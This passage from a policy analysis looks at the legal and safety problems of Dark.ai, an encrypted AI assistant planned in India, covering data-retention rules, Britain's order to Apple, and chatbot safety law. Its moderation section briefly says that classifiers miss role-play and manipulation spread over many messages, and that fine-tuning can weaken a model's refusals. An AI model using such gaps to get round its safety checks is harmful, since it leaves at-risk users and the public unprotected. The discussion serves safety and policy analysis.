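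These directions plainly apply to Eternal, but they don't define a log. The term most naturally means records of logins, errors and network connections. The directions don't require a company to record what a customer typed, and a system that never writes plaintext outside the TEE has no such log to enable. They do, however, make a "no logs at all" service very hard to run from India. A relay operated by another company, like the one Meta uses, would at least keep users' network addresses out of Eternal's records.

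A stricter rule requires data centres, cloud providers and VPN providers to keep customers' verified names, addresses and reasons for using the service for five years after the customers leave. ExpressVPN, the company behind ExpressAI, removed its servers from India in 2022 because of this rule. A consumer assistant probably doesn't count as a cloud provider under the rule. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if Eternal rents out private copies of Dark.ai to businesses.

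Separately from CERT-In's rules, section 69B of the Act lets the government monitor and collect traffic data for cybersecurity. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Information Technology (Procedure and safeguard for Monitoring and Collecting Traffic Data* (2009) sets out the procedure for using this power.

### A year of retention from May 2027

The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* may be the biggest legal problem for Goyal's wish to leave no trace. Most duties under the Rules begin 18 months after publication, and Mondaq's *Data Retention And Deletion Under The DPDP Act* gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for the retention and erasure duties. If Eternal launches Dark.ai on schedule, the assistant will have been running for about four and a half months by then.

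Rule 8(3) requires organisations of any size that decide how to process personal data to keep "such personal data, associated traffic data and other logs of the processing" (quoted by Mondaq) for at least a year. According to SFLC.in's *Initial Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, the data must be kept for the purposes in the rules' Seventh Schedule, which include state security and answering lawful requests.

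The founder's question is linked to her account, so it is probably personal data about her, and a TEE that answers it is processing that data. Read literally, the rule would require Eternal to keep the question for a year, but the TEE in the earlier example erased it within seconds.

Eternal has a few possible ways out:

- It could argue that the duty covers account details and technical logs but not the content of chats. This is the most sensible reading of a rule about records of processing, though the words "such personal data" count against it.
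- It could keep each question as ciphertext under the user's key. That satisfies the duty to keep the data, but a file that nobody at Eternal can open would be of little use to an official who asked for it.
- It could separate chats from identities so thoroughly that they stop being personal data. A question that names the user's own company makes this difficult.

A business that gives its staff Dark.ai may face the duty itself, because the rule also covers processing by a supplier on its behalf. Other companies besides Eternal would also want clarification, since temporary chats, zero-retention contracts and Meta's Incognito Chat all raise the same question in India.

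| Indian rule | Does it apply to Dark.ai? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 and the 2009 rules | Yes | Whether Eternal encrypts the data or controls a key |
| Section 69A blocking | Yes | When the government would use it |
| CERT-In logs and incident reports | Yes | How much detail a log must contain |
| CERT-In five-year customer records | Probably not | Whether a version for businesses is a cloud service |
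| Traceability of the first sender | Not as announced | Whether Eternal adds messaging between users |
| One-year retention | From 13 May 2027 | Whether it covers the text of chats |

The rules for intermediaries keep changing. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 require them to remind users of certain rules every three months (SCC Online, 2026). Where technically feasible, they must also give synthetic content permanent embedded markers that can identify the computer resource used to make it (Lexplosion). This could be a problem for Dark.ai if it ever generates images. In the spring, MeitY proposed further amendments to strengthen compliance with its advisories and directions, and took comments until 14 April (MeitY, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders*, 2026). Such changes could let the ministry create new duties for intermediaries without writing a new rule each time.

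### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025, Britain's Home Office reportedly used a technical capability notice to demand a change to Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups with keys that only the user's devices hold. Such a notice is a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to maintain the ability to provide data. *The Washington Post* revealed the order on 7 February and said it covered users worldwide.

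Apple did not have the keys, so it could not hand them over. It could have built a new way in, but on 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret.

The American government also objected. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October, the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' backups. Recipients may not disclose such orders, so the public learns about them through leaks and tribunal rulings.

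British customers lost Apple's encryption even though it was never broken. Apple had the money to litigate, the support of the US government and a product it could withdraw from one country. Eternal would have none of these advantages in India. It plans to launch globally, so other governments could also send it orders.

A public log of software versions would make it harder to change the software secretly, but it would not let Eternal refuse an order. Goyal could accurately promise only that Eternal cannot read chats with the current software and that outsiders could tell if the software changed. Eternal could also commit to shutting down the service in a country before weakening it there, as Apple did with one setting, though making that commitment in its home market would be risky.

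### Moderation by software that nobody watches

The design that stops officials from reading chats also stops Eternal's safety staff. If a customer asks for help poisoning a relative, no employee can review the chat, warn anyone or call the police.

Automated checks can still work inside the TEE, as Christakis and Swire describe for Meta's Incognito Chat. The model is trained to refuse some requests. Separate classifier programs, including Meta's Llama Guard 2, check the user's message and the model's reply, and can trigger a refusal on their own. The refusal leaves the TEE encrypted like any other answer, so Meta sets the threshold without seeing which users cross it. The system can also temporarily block someone who keeps trying to bypass the checks, and can direct a suicidal user to expert help, without Meta learning what the person wrote.

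Christakis and Swire don't consider this a full substitute. The checks will miss ambiguous requests, new tricks, role-play that hides a real intention, and manipulation spread over many messages. Ordinary services miss these too, but their staff can study the failures. Meta can do so only when a user reports an exchange, which sends it to the company in readable form.

Suppose Dark.ai has 50,000 subscribers who each send 20 questions a day, and ten of those million questions are truly dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of dangerous questions and wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand would flag nine dangerous questions and about 1,000 harmless ones. An ordinary provider could have staff read all the flagged questions, but Eternal would have no human reviewers and would have to rely on the classifier alone. Refusing 1,000 harmless questions a day would irritate some customers,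 but automatically reporting every flagged question to the police would be indefensible, since more than 99% of the reports would be mistaken.

Eternal therefore has to rely heavily on the model's own refusals, which its fine-tuning could weaken. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when the training examples are harmless. A company that tells its models not to please users could also make them less tactful with someone in distress. Eternal should retest refusals and crisis responses after each round of fine-tuning.

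A user in crisis is more likely than a poisoner. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share of 50,000 subscribers would be 75 people a week. The share may be different among founders and scientists, but there is no reason to assume it is zero.

Inside the TEE, the model can respond supportively and give a helpline number. If the user has turned memory on, it could also detect that she has sounded worse each day. It can't send the conversation to a trained person for review. Eternal could reasonably add an emergency contact whom the user chooses in advance. Her phone could then offer to message that person without involving Eternal.

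### No knowledge, no liability

A provider that can't read chats may also be harder to sue. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability", and point out that much recent litigation against chatbot companies depends on what the provider knew or should have known. They cite the suits against OpenAI over the violence at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, two cases about the suicides of minors, and a criminal investigation in Florida. Careful monitoring creates a record that plaintiffs can later use against the provider, and Meta's design removes most of that record. The legal risk from such records gives companies a perverse incentive not to monitor.

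The protection is incomplete because plaintiffs can still argue that the company should have known its product was dangerous. Christakis and Swire expect this argument to move to the design stage, when the company chooses its classifiers and what the model will refuse. For Dark.ai, the evidence would be Eternal's choice of base model, its fine-tuning and its tests. Encryption doesn't hide any of these from Eternal, and a court could demand the documents.

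Indian law may be even stricter. It shields intermediaries from liability for other people's material under certain conditions, but Dark.ai's answers come from Eternal's own model. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who handles a record "on behalf of another person". Eternal fits that definition reasonably well when it stores a user's encrypted memories, but much less well when its model writes her an answer.

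### The argument over unreadable assistants

Police forces and child-safety organisations have raised concerns about encrypted messaging for years. The FBI, Interpol and the British children's charity NSPCC, among others, argued that default encryption on Instagram would create a "dark space" for child abuse material. Meta ended Instagram's optional encrypted messages on 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat. Meta said few people had used them, though some outside observers suspected it was responding to the pressure.

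With chatbots, these critics can add that the company makes one of the two participants in the conversation, rather than only carrying other people's words. Christakis and Swire accept that this creates a new gap in accountability, because the provider produces text it cannot inspect. They expect police to cite Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI was criticised for not alerting the authorities, and to argue that an encrypted assistant rules out such a warning from the start.

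Supporters answer that the police have no interest in the overwhelming majority of conversations, and that keeping them readable puts every user at risk, because hackers, dishonest employees and other governments can also exploit a provider's ability to read chats. Swire and two colleagues have argued elsewhere that investigators live in a "Golden Age of Surveillance", with location records, device metadata, facial recognition and ordinary cloud backups to draw on. On this view, the police can still investigate after losing one source of evidence.

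The supporters are more convincing about investigating crimes, when the police can seize devices and collect other records, than about preventing them. If someone has told only a chatbot what he plans to do, location data won't reveal it. We can't tell from the handful of notorious cases how often a provider's warning would have prevented violence. For Dark.ai's intended market, the benefit of confidentiality is large and the likely number of violent users is small. A free version "open for all", which Eternal's management has mentioned, would change that balance.

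### What chatbot safety laws ask for

A company that cannot read its users' chats could probably still comply with the American chatbot laws that deal most directly with self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol against producing suicidal or self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect such expressions and make a similar referral. Software in the TEE can do all of this, and neither law requires an employee to read the chat.

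From July 2027, California will also require operators to report annually how many crisis referrals they made. The TEE could release a daily total without revealing who received them. If the service had only 20 users in a region, a total might still identify someone, so Eternal should release only large totals.

It is less clear whether Dark.ai is a companion chatbot. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as business operations or technical help. Goyal wants people to talk to Dark.ai "without being judged", and it will remember them, so Eternal would be wise to assume that California's law applies. New York's definition also requires the system to ask unprompted questions about emotions, which Dark.ai may never do.

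Minors are a harder case because several of California's duties apply when the operator knows that a user is under 18, and a company that can't read chats is less likely to know. In India, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and, from May 2027, will require verifiable parental consent. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes the government order that clarified the consent rules for children. Eternal would have to establish age at sign-up. An outside company could check a document and tell Eternal only that the customer is an adult, which would add little to what Eternal already knows about paying subscribers.

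Legal duties to report a crime usually apply only to those who know about it. American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but expressly does not require them to search for it. India's child protection law likewise requires people who know of an offence to report it. If Eternal cannot read Dark.ai conversations, it could comply with both laws while reporting almost nothing, which critics of Dark.ai object to.

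### What governments and regulated businesses would need

Governments and regulated businesses have good reasons to want a confidential assistant. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. But these organisations also have to keep records, investigate their staff and answer to regulators, so a chat that only the employee can open would often break their rules.

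American broker-dealers must generally keep business communications for at least three years, so communicating about business "without leaving a trace" would generally break that rule. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose staff did business over channels such as WhatsApp without keeping the messages. Government departments in many countries also have to preserve official records and search them when citizens ask for information.

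Goyal's promise makes it difficult to write the contract Indian banks would want. The Reserve Bank of India's 2023 directions on outsourced technology require banks to ensure that they and the regulator can access the banks' data and records held by the supplier. Banks must also report cyber incidents within six hours. Eternal couldn't give an inspector readable chats, so the bank would have to hold the key and provide them itself.

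Hospitals in the United States still need a contract with a cloud company that stores only encrypted patient records and has no key. Under the health department's guidance, the company is a "business associate" with contractual and security duties. A cloud service for American federal agencies usually needs authorisation under a security programme called FedRAMP, and its encryption has to use modules validated under a federal standard, FIPS 140. The standards agency NIST treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as plaintext. Indian public bodies commonly buy cloud services from providers that MeitY has approved after a government audit, with the data kept in India.

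All this suggests a separate product for organisations. The customer would hold the master key, decide how long to keep chats and let a few named officers open them under recorded conditions. Eternal would still be unable to read anything, so it could keep its central promise. Employees would need to know that their employer could read their chats, and the app should say so on the screen where they type.

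Some government buyers would insist on running the whole system in their own data centre. That would remove most of the questions about Eternal's hardware and logs, but Eternal would have to hand over its fine-tuned weights and say which model it started from. If it started from Kimi or GLM, which are Chinese models, some governments will want to know much more before letting the system process their documents, even on a machine with no connection to China.
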